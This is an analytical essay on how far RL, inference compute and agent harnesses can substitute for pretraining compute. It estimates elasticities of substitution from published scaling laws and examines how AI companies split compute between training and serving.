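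Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on scientific text, combined with majority voting, improved the MATH score of Google's Minerva model as much as using 1.2 million times more compute would have. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high. On the eighth test in their repeat calculation, the larger model scored below the smaller one, so the curve of score against compute sloped downwards. The calculation therefore equated step-by-step reasoning with multiplying compute by 0.05, even though the reasoning improved the score.

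Many agent tasks have no curve, and so no value of C′, because a bare model can't browse a website or run a program however much pretraining it has had. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agents with other agents instead.

### The same model in different harnesses

In some published results, the same model scores very differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, and 34% with a general-purpose harness. In *Harness Effect*, Donahue (2026) collected 64 cases where the same model was tested in two harnesses and found a median difference of about 16 points.

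Some of these gaps come from harnesses that don't suit the task, and some from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a gap of 26.7 points for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to four tasks, and the noise in a single run was about two.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated identical runs to measure the role of chance. On the 45 hardest repair tasks, repeating a run typically changed the result on 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed it on 13%, and switching the model changed it on 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions.

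METR (2026) similarly found that Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses, did no better than METR's scaffolds when it measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. In 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, models accounted for 88% of the variance, scaffolds for 8% and pairings for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5% in the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. With so few runs, the scaffold's share there could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

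Shares of variance understate the importance of scaffolds because variance squares differences. In standard deviations, Bulut's scaffold effects on Terminal-Bench are about 30% as large as the model effects. For a task that an average agent solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better raises the success rate to about 62%, compared with about 82% for a model one standard deviation better. The shares also depend on the sample, since including weak old models increases the share that models explain.

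Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared five leading models in four harnesses, plus Claude and GPT in their makers' own. Their scores show that the balance between model and harness changes with the task:

| Test | Gap between a model's best and worst harness | Gap between the best and worst model in one harness |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 5 to 14 points | 4 to 15 points |
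| ALE-CLI (professional computer work) | 6 to 16 points | 8 to 15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 6 to 27 points | 43 to 54 points |

In the openJiuwen harness, all five models scored within 4 points of one another on TUA-Bench, but their scores on Terminal-Bench 4 ranged from 8% to 54%. A good harness could make up for a weaker model on TUA-Bench but not on Terminal-Bench 4. Each score comes from a single run, so chance widens all of these gaps somewhat.

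The best harness also depended on the model. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Li and colleagues traced many such differences to simple faults. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical errors, which stopped 55 runs, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3. Liu and Han found OpenCode 8 to 9 points behind on one model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Fixing a fault like this can recover many points, but the gain comes only once.

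### A small model in a better harness

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing whether a harness can replace training compute. They had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite a small model's harness. They then compared the small model in its new harness with a model that was larger or did more reasoning but ran in the basic harness.

On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges from the facts of a case, gpt-oss-20b in the new harness beat gpt-oss-120b by 16 points on single attempts. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute, so the harness had a compute-equivalent gain of more than nine. But the larger model led when both had 11 or more attempts, so by that measure the gain was below nine. At 64 attempts, the larger model had solved 60% of the problems and the smaller one 56%.

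The pattern was similar on HotpotQA. With the same limits on model calls and searches per attempt, Qwen3-8B in an improved harness beat Qwen3-32B on single attempts overall. But it solved only 71% to 73% of the hard questions within 128 attempts, compared with 78% for the larger model. After Kim and colleagues optimised the harness again with more hard questions, the small model almost matched the larger one on single attempts at hard questions, at 59.3% against 59.5%, but still solved only 73% within 128 attempts. Like RL in the chess experiments, the harness did more to make the model reliable than to extend the range of problems it could solve.

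More pretraining usually helps on many kinds of task, whereas an optimised harness may not help on tasks it wasn't tuned for. The harness tuned on LawBench and two other classification tests scored 6 to 11 points lower than the basic one on three new tests at 64 attempts.

The experiment overstates how well the harness replaces pretraining, for two reasons. The larger models were tested without harnesses optimised for them, though any developer with a larger model could build one. Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, also designed the new harness, so the result depends partly on that model's pretraining.

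### Do stronger models gain less?

On ordinary software repair, the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared leaderboard scores in *Beyond the Model* and found that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model's scores were closer to the maximum, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because OpenHands also improved the odds of success by only about 28% for the newer model, compared with 77% for the older one. Bulut excluded the older model's mini-SWE-agent run because its task-by-task results contradict the reported score. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those for Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

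Hu and colleagues also ran their own tests on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained 0.6 points. A complicated harness may help little when a model is too weak to use it or strong enough to work without it.

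The result reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch. OpenCode consistently helped only the strongest models, adding 8.8 points for the best Qwen model and 7.3 for the best DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine that developers may have trained their models on, while large open-ended projects leave more for the harness to organise. So a richer harness makes up for a weaker model on familiar tasks, but on new ones it mainly helps models that are already strong.

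### Combining techniques

No combination of techniques has come close to replacing a 15,000-fold increase in training compute, which is what six techniques worth a factor of 5 each would do if their gains multiplied. DeepMind's AlphaCode used six techniques for fine-tuning and for choosing among candidate programs, and together they raised the share of problems solved by a 1-billion-parameter model from 6.7% to 12.2%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the combined gain was worth about a 6-fold increase in training compute. They suspect that each additional technique for the same task helps less, but say they have too little data to measure this.

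Hu and colleagues measured how each part of a harness affects the score by adding one part at a time to mini-SWE-agent and testing the best Qwen model on ProgramBench. File tools added 4.6 points, and copies of the model with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9. Copies with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the score. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 points, less than the 10.5 points from summing the two largest gains. The shortfall may be partly due to the harmful parts, and the useful parts may also overlap.

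### Training the scaffold into the model

In 2023, users had to prompt a model to reason step by step. Reasoning models do it unprompted because RL trained them to. Post-training has taken over this function from the scaffold, so step-by-step prompts will add little when harnesses are compared on a newer model.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to work without its harness. *Harness-Zero* (2026) identified 28 behaviours that a model showed only inside a specialised harness, then trained the model to work without it. The trained model showed those behaviours in an average of 82.3% of the relevant cases. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), trained models did as well or better without the harness, and putting it back could make results worse. On LawBench, the trained model had learned to weigh possible charges against each other, but the harness steered it towards similar past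 cases with obvious but wrong charges.

A model can absorb only part of what its scaffolding does through training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the possibility that reproducing a whole harness takes a larger model than carrying out each of its steps, though longer reasoning may make up for some of the missing size. The need for outside information is a firmer limit, because training can teach a model when to search and what to look for but can't give it the contents of a page written after training ends.

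### Scaffold or extra inference?

Many scaffolds work partly by running the model more. With the LATS scaffold, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on programming problems using an estimated tenth of the training compute but about 80 times the inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 100 times more inference compute can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The extra inference, rather than the scaffold's design, could therefore account for the whole gain.

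A fair test would give the simpler harness the same token budget, for instance through extra attempts, and credit the scaffold only with the remaining gain. The HotpotQA experiment comes close to this by limiting calls and searches. On ProgramBench, the full set of parts gained its 7.4 points with a modest increase in tokens, 16% more input and 38% more output. The general-purpose copies used 52% more input tokens with the DeepSeek model and lowered its score.

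Some harnesses waste compute. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses running the same model, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. In Li and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, Pi used less inference compute than DeepSeek's harness and scored higher, solving 60% of tasks at $4.66 per task compared with 52% at $19.94.

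## What elasticities do the scaling results imply?

There is no accepted estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between pretraining compute and RL, inference compute or scaffolding. Published formulas imply values slightly below 1 for RL and inference over the ranges that researchers have tested, and little or no substitution beyond some point. These values are rough, and even when σ is just below 1, replacing a small amount of pretraining compute can take a very large amount of the other input.

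Two published papers estimate σ for related questions. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) estimates it for parameters and training text, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it for compute and staff in AI research. Every other σ below is a new calculation from other researchers' formulas, not a result they reported.

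### Substitution in orders of magnitude

Most of the evidence on AI inputs comes in orders of magnitude, so it helps to rewrite the definition of σ in those terms. Let T be pretraining compute, I another input, and s the number of tenfold increases in I that make up for one tenfold cut in T. The marginal rate of substitution is then s × I/T, and along an isoquant:

1/σ = 1 + (change in ln s) / (change in ln(I/T))

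If s stays constant, σ is 1, whatever the value of s. If s rises as pretraining gets scarcer, σ is below 1, and if s falls, σ is above 1.

Suppose the first tenfold cut in pretraining compute requires 10 times as much inference compute, and the next tenfold cut requires a further 100-fold increase. Between the middle of the first step and the middle of the second, s doubles and I/T rises about 300-fold, so σ is about 0.89. Although the second cut requires a much larger increase in inference compute, σ stays close to 1 because I/T changes so much. When inputs vary by orders of magnitude, the difference between a σ of 0.9 and a σ of 1 matters a great deal.

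### Parameters and text

The Chinchilla law adds the error from too few parameters, A/N^α, to the error from too little text, B/D^β. Applying the definition of σ to it gives:

σ = (x + y) / [(1 + β)x + (1 + α)y], where x = αA/N^α and y = βB/D^β

This elasticity always lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), which is 0.75 to 0.78 with the published exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hao and Merrill derive an equivalent formula, simplify it by averaging the two exponents, and get 0.76. The full formula also gives 0.76 for Chinchilla's actual size and amount of training text.

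Parameters and text are therefore complements, but developers can trade one for the other to some extent. A model trained on half of Chinchilla's text would need about 345 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and about 2.5 times as much training compute, to reach the same loss. A model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters or less than about 320 billion tokens of text could not reach that loss, however much it had of the other.

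In their model of a profit-maximising AI company, Hao and Merrill replace this law with one in which parameters and text work only in fixed proportions, so σ is zero. They consider this a reasonable approximation, and it simplifies the algebra. But it rules out the trade described in the last paragraph, which a company short of text might well want to make.

The value of σ depends on the exponents, which vary between studies. It is lower when the two errors shrink faster as their inputs grow. Hao and Merrill list other fits to language models, which imply values from 0.73 to 0.85. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the exponents were 0.40 for parameters and 0.68 for text, which puts σ between 0.60 and 0.71.

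### Training and inference compute

Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* assumes that s is constant for training and inference compute, so σ is exactly 1 in its production function. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the simplest version of this assumption, in which a developer who doubles training compute can halve inference compute and get the same performance.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives a more detailed theory, in which reasoning is a partly random search through skills and a language model's proficiency at each skill depends on its pretraining loss. The isoquants are roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes, so σ is again close to 1. This result comes from simulating the theoretical model rather than from measuring how real systems trade the two inputs.

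Straight-line trends can't continue forever. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combined techniques could reduce the training compute needed for most tasks by a factor of 100 or 1,000 at most. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every release period, scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. For a target score above a model's plateau, σ is effectively zero.

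The measured exchange rates can't show how σ changes on the way to that limit. A finding that it takes 14 times as many tokens to offset a tenfold cut in training gives one value of s, at one score on one test. Estimating σ requires at least two values of s along the same isoquant.

The Train-to-Test law of Roberts and colleagues gives a little more information about curvature. Their first version adds a term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla law for the error from making too few attempts. If parameters and text grow in the best proportion, the pretraining error is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. The two errors then add as before, so σ between pretraining compute and the number of attempts lies between 0.87 and 1/(1 + γ). σ is below 1 for any positive γ, but only because the equation adds the errors.

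The second version allows success rates to vary between problems. In the earlier example with a Beta distribution, a model with an average success rate of 5% solved 48% of the problems in 1,000 attempts. If a + b stays at 2, a model with an average rate of 10% needs only about 36 attempts to solve the same share, and one with an average rate of 2.5% needs about 690,000. If each tenfold cut in pretraining halves the average rate, σ is about 0.91.

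Both calculations count attempts rather than FLOP. Attempts cost less with a smaller model, so σ for inference compute would be somewhat different.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The chess law of Shen and colleagues is the best basis for a calculation about RL, because it comes from experiments that varied both inputs. It gives a model's score as f(L), which depends on its pretraining loss L, plus a slope g for each tenfold increase in RL above 10^20 FLOP. The fitted f is:

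f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

They also fitted this curve at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP of RL. At any given loss, half the difference between those two curves is the average gain from a tenfold increase in RL. The gain from pretraining follows from their version of the Chinchilla law, in which loss has a floor of 0.412. The loss above that floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.25 when parameters and tokens grow in the best proportion.

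Write f′ and g′ for the changes in f and g per tenfold increase in pretraining, and f″ for the change in f′. Then s = f′/g, and at 10^20 FLOP of RL:

1/σ = 1 + (2g′/g − f″/f′) / [2.3 × (1 + s)]

The table applies this to a weaker and a stronger pretrained model.

| | Loss of 0.50 | Loss of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved after 10^20 FLOP of RL | 24% | 43% |
| Gain per tenfold increase in RL (g) | 3.8 points | 5.5 points |
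| Gain per tenfold increase in pretraining, at the local rate (f′) | 14 points | 11 points |
| Tenfold increases in RL that match one in pretraining (s) | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 2g′/g | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| f″/f′ | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| σ | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The term 2g′/g is positive because RL works better on models with more pretraining, and this pushes σ below 1. If the RL slope were the same for every model, σ would be about 1.01 at a loss of 0.50 and 0.96 at 0.45.

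The other term depends on the shape of f. On a logarithmic compute scale, the fitted curve bends upwards for weaker models and downwards for stronger ones, with the change at a loss of about 0.49. Shen and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it balanced accuracy with simplicity and behaved sensibly outside the range of the data. If f were instead a straight line in the loss, with the same slope at each point, σ would be 0.89 in both columns. The data show fairly clearly that f falls as loss rises, but they are much weaker evidence about its curvature.

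Substitution isn't easy here, even though σ is above 0.9. If we start from the stronger model, the formula requires about 800 times as much RL to make up for a tenfold cut in pretraining. A second tenfold cut multiplies the required RL by about another million. These multiples are large mainly because s is already 2.1 at the start and then rises.

Those amounts lie far outside the tested range, and real RL would probably stop helping before it reached them. Shen and colleagues estimated the highest share of puzzles that RL could get ten versions of their 20-million-parameter model to solve. They trained only this size long enough to see the curves flatten. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and were higher for versions with a lower pretraining loss. A version with a 12% ceiling can't reach 40% with any amount of RL, so σ is zero for that target.

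The law predicts scores quite well, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points for a run left out of the fit. The error rose to about 5 points for runs of the largest model when the law was fitted only to smaller models. But σ depends on how slopes change, and estimates of those changes can be far off even when the predicted scores are close. The chess data support only the conclusion that σ was probably a little below 1 in the tested range.

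### Why the best mix changes with the budget

The same law gives a reason to doubt that any single σ could describe pretraining and RL. The constant-elasticity form is homothetic, meaning that the marginal rate of substitution depends only on the ratio of the inputs. At fixed prices, a developer with ten times the budget should therefore buy ten times as much of each.

In the chess calculations, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget grew. The calculations count a FLOP of pretraining and a FLOP of RL equally, so at the best split, s equals pretraining compute divided by RL compute. A 20% share therefore implies an s of 4, and a 28% share implies an s of about 2.6. This means that replacing an order of magnitude of pretraining took fewer orders of magnitude of RL at larger budgets.

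The exact shares are uncertain, because the score hardly changes when a developer moves slightly away from the best split. But Shen and colleagues found that the whole range of nearly optimal shares rose with the budget, and that changing the reference amount of RL shifted the shares by only a few percentage points. So the function isn't homothetic. An analyst who fits the standard constant-elasticity form to models of different sizes would mistake an effect of scale for substitution or a change in technology.

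### What company spending can and can't reveal

Economists often estimate σ from what companies buy. If a company minimises its costs, it chooses a mix at which the marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of prices. When one input gets cheaper, the size of the company's response reveals how easily the inputs replace each other. Whitfill and Wu applied this method to AI research, asking whether more research work could make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. (They were interested in whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips.) Their equation is:

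ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2, and if it uses only 1.41 times as much, σ is 0.5.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the fewer than 30 observations covers one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook, compute prices from GPU rental rates, and wages from financial statements or, failing that, from job advertisements, pay websites and similar sources. They had to guess research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

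The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second estimate replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing. With this change, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers only work in fixed proportions.

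A simplified example can produce both answers. If compute becomes ten times cheaper per FLOP relative to wages, and a company uses 400 times as much research compute per employee, then σ is ln 400 / ln 10, or 2.6. But if frontier models also grow 1,000-fold over the same period, a frontier-sized experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only 0.4 times as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen proportionally much less than their relative price has risen, so σ is ln 0.4 / ln 0.01, or 0.2.

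Neither version is convincing. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. The version based on experiments assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of its two inputs, never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

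They also ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimates were 1.49 and −0.77. With DeepMind alone, whose wage data are the best, they were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they changed only how they calculated compute prices, the estimate of σ for raw compute fell to 0.89, and a value below 1 would make compute and labour complements.

### Obstacles to a better estimate

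The spending method is hard to apply to pretraining and RL because it requires their relative price to change. Both run on the same kinds of chips, so a FLOP costs roughly the same in either. Developers nevertheless raised post-training compute from about a hundredth of pretraining compute to a much larger fraction. Since the relative price barely moved, this shift must mostly reflect better methods, larger budgets or new kinds of training tasks, so it is very weak evidence about σ.

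Comparing the capabilities of released models has a different problem, because RL and longer reasoning have tended to arrive together. To separate their effects, researchers need some models with a lot of RL and little reasoning, and others with the opposite mix, but developers have no commercial reason to build them.

Technical progress can also look like substitution. Suppose a new model matches one from two years earlier with a tenth of the pretraining compute and ten times as much RL. The raw compute figures give an s of 1. But at the rate Patel and Han measured, two years of better text and training recipes make each FLOP of pretraining about 3.5 times as effective, so the effective cut was only about 2.8-fold and the true s is about 2.2. If RL methods also improved, effective RL grew more than ten-fold, and s is higher still. A curve drawn from several such pairs of models would therefore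 reflect progress in pretraining and RL as well as σ.

Leading developers publish very little about how much compute they use at each stage. Open models are better documented, but their training recipes differ. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, especially across different model families. Comparing two such models would suggest that pretraining makes models worse. Their estimates of the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute, so they are a safer basis for comparison.

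A benchmark's maximum score changes the slopes that researchers fit, although in principle it doesn't change σ. On the easiest chess puzzles, the best-pretrained models quickly approached the maximum, so their measured gains from RL were small. Someone who looked only at those puzzles could conclude that pretraining reduces the benefit of RL, which is the opposite of the result on harder puzzles.

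Averaging over different tasks can even produce a σ higher than the σ of any individual task. For example, a benchmark might give equal weight to mathematics, with a score of √(T × I), and factual recall, with a score of T. For mathematics σ is 1, while increasing I does not improve recall at all. For the average score, σ is 1.5 at one unit of each input. A developer who cuts pretraining can keep the average constant by raising I until the gain in mathematics offsets the loss in recall. Substitution then looks easy on the average score, although the model is worse for a user who needs facts.

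Scaffolding poses an extra problem because it has no natural unit. If a harness always has the same compute-equivalent gain, output depends on that gain multiplied by T, so σ is 1 when scaffolding is measured by the gain. If an analyst instead counts techniques, each worth a fivefold increase in compute, the same facts give a σ of 1.6 with one technique and 1.3 with two. Until researchers agree on a unit of scaffolding, its σ will depend on which unit the analyst chooses.

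### The trouble with a constant elasticity

Even perfect data might not yield a single useful elasticity, because the constant-elasticity form treats the inputs too symmetrically. It makes both inputs essential when σ is 1 or less, so that output is zero if either input is zero, and makes neither essential when σ is above 1. Language models fit neither case, because pretraining is nearly essential and RL is not. A base model with no RL can still translate a paragraph or complete a program. But as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that starts from random parameters would almost never produce text that earns a reward, so RL would have almost nothing to reinforce.

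Board games are an exception. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo by learning only from play against itself. So RL can completely replace imitation in a game with clear rules and a limited set of moves. Whether pretraining is essential depends on the task as well as the amount of compute.

The form can also give implausible results when the mix changes a lot. Suppose s is 1 when a developer spends equally on pretraining and RL, meaning that a tenfold increase in either is equally valuable. With a constant σ of 0.5, s would have been 0.01 when RL used a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, so raising RL by about 2% would have matched a tenfold increase in pretraining. With a constant σ of 2, s would have been 10, and matching that increase would have taken ten billion times as much RL. Neither result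 is believable, but a σ of 0.9 gives a more reasonable s of 0.6.

Values of σ close to 1 avoid these absurdities, but they leave open the most important question, which is whether some pretraining compute is irreplaceable. If both inputs have equal weights, the irreplaceable fraction is 1/2 when σ is 0.5, 1/8 when it is 0.75, 1/512 when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 1. An estimate of 0.9 with an error of 0.1 is therefore too imprecise to determine whether any pretraining compute is irreplaceable, or how much.

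Letting σ vary is more realistic, with σ staying near 1 while extra RL or inference still helps and falling towards zero as a model approaches its ceiling. Economists have functions that allow this, but each extra parameter requires more data to estimate, and there is already too little data to estimate one. In practice, the exchange rate s and the point at which substitution stops are more informative than an average σ.

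The table collects the estimates, with the confidence each one deserves as a description of current frontier models.

| Result | Inputs | σ | Where it applies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, as analysed by Hao and Merrill | Parameters and text | 0.76 (0.73 to 0.85 with other fits) | Pretraining loss only | Fairly high that it is below 1 |
| Constant exchange rate, Epoch AI | Training and inference compute | 1, by assumption | Up to a 100- or 1,000-fold saving in training for most tasks; near 0 beyond | Low |
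| Train-to-Test law, Roberts and colleagues | Pretraining compute and number of attempts | Below 1; about 0.91 in the worked example | Fitted to models under 1 billion parameters, with a perfect checker | Low |
| Chess law, Shen and colleagues | Pretraining and RL compute | 0.92 to 0.94 (0.89 to 1.01 under other assumptions) | Medium-difficulty puzzles at 10^20 FLOP of RL; 0 above a model's ceiling | Low |
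| Compute-equivalent gains | Pretraining compute and scaffolding | No meaningful value | Nowhere, without a unit for scaffolding | None |
| Company spending, Whitfill and Wu | Research compute and research staff | 2.58 or about 0, depending on the definition of compute | Four companies, 2014 to 2024 | Very low, and for a different question |

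## When is it cheaper to substitute?

An elasticity measures how readily one input can replace another, but developers also have to compare costs. They pay for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. Training a model less and spending more compute on each answer is therefore cheaper if it will answer only a few questions. If it will answer billions, even a small saving on each answer soon covers the cost of extra training.

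### The cheapest mix

Let T be training compute, I the inference compute per query, and Q the number of queries over the model's lifetime. Suppose that a tenfold increase in I always makes up for a tenfold cut in T. Then all mixes with the same product T × I are equally good, and the developer's problem is to:

minimise T + Q × I, subject to T × I = K

K is a constant that depends on the quality required. Replacing I with K/T gives a total cost of T + QK/T, which is lowest when T = √(QK). The serving cost, Q × I, then also equals √(QK), so the developer should spend equal amounts on training and serving. Since 1% more training allows 1% less inference per query, more training saves money as long as serving costs more than training.

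The table shows the cheapest mix for two models of the same quality, with K set at 10^39.

| | Used a thousand times | Used a trillion times |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Inference compute per query | 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Inference compute for all queries | 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Total compute per query, including training | 2 × 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^13 |

The heavily used model gets about 32,000 times as much training compute and uses 32,000 times less inference compute per query. Using either design for the other job would take about 16,000 times as much compute as necessary.

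Total compute grows only with the square root of the number of queries, Q, so a hundred times as many queries take ten times as much compute. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. Any number of copies of a model can share one training run, whereas human experts must each be educated separately.

The left-hand column isn't realistic, because 10^21 FLOP is about a six-hundredth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, and no amount of inference would let such a model match one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer could cut training only 1,000-fold, to 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, inference for all thousand queries would use 0.1% as much compute as training. Splitting compute equally between training and inference minimizes the total only where more inference can still make up for less training. Someone with a thousand hard questions would rent a widely used model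 and run it for longer, because its other users already cover most of the training cost.

### Other exchange rates

If cutting training compute (T) tenfold requires raising inference compute per query (I) by a factor of 10^s, the constraint becomes T^s × I = K. Training with 1% more compute then saves s% of the inference compute, so for Q queries, the mix that uses the least total compute has T = s × Q × I. Training should therefore get s/(1 + s) of the total, and serving should get the rest.

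Epoch AI illustrates this with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10^23 FLOP) and an s of 2. If the developer splits the budget equally, with 150 for training and 150 for inference, then raising training by a factor of 10^0.1 and cutting inference by a factor of 10^0.2 leaves quality unchanged and lowers the total to about 283. If the developer starts from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

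If it takes 10 to 100 times as much inference to make up for a tenfold cut in training, total compute is lowest when training gets between 50% and 67% of it. Splitting compute equally would therefore waste at most about 6%. The best split would give one side ten times as much compute as the other only if s, the number of tenfold increases in inference needed to offset a tenfold cut in training, were 10 or 0.1. Epoch AI finds no support for values that extreme.

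Errors in forecasting demand can cost more. Epoch AI's calculation assumes developers know how much people will use a model. With a one-for-one exchange rate, a developer who gets ten times as many queries as expected and doesn't retrain the model spends about 74% more than necessary.

These fixed shares also depend on σ being 1. The number of queries works like the price of inference per query, so under the constant-elasticity form, the ratio of serving cost to training cost grows as Q^(1 − σ). With a σ of 0.9, going from a thousand queries to a trillion raises that ratio about eightfold. If σ is a little below 1, as the published formulas suggest, serving should take a growing share of compute as use increases.

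### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI developed its argument to explain an apparent coincidence, that a year of serving customers took roughly as much compute as a training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took around 10 trillion tokens, and each required about three times as much compute as a generated token, so a training run used about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

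More recent figures are also fairly close to an even split between inference and research and development (R&D). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic moved further from an even split in the first half of 2026, when most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

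But most R&D compute doesn't go into the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed this spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If final runs took the same share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2025, the company spent about ten times as much on serving as on final training runs.

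Whether that contradicts the theory depends on how the cost of experiments grows with the cost of the final run. If every dollar spent on the final run requires another nine on experiments, the developer minimises 10T + Q × I. Total R&D (10T) should then cost as much as serving (Q × I), as it roughly does in OpenAI's figures. If experiments cost the same regardless of the final run's size, the final run alone should cost as much as serving, and OpenAI's runs look much too small.

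Training also takes a larger share of a growing company's budget because the company pays for it before most of the customers arrive. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on training and serving each model, but pays for the training a year earlier. If its spending quadruples every year, training will take 80% of the budget each year. Anthropic's large R&D share is therefore compatible with equal spending on training and serving over a model's lifetime.

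The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable either. Both sell access to their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's inference spending therefore leaves out some use of its models.

### Smaller models and more text

The Chinchilla formula shows how overtraining, or training a smaller model on extra text, saves inference compute at the cost of more pretraining. The table gives three ways to reach the same loss as Chinchilla. The first row is the cheapest to train. (The published formula favours a smaller model and more text than DeepMind used for Chinchilla itself.)

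| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token served (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 2.7 trillion | 4.9 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^10 |
| 15 billion | 6.6 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 7.5 billion | 32 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^10 |

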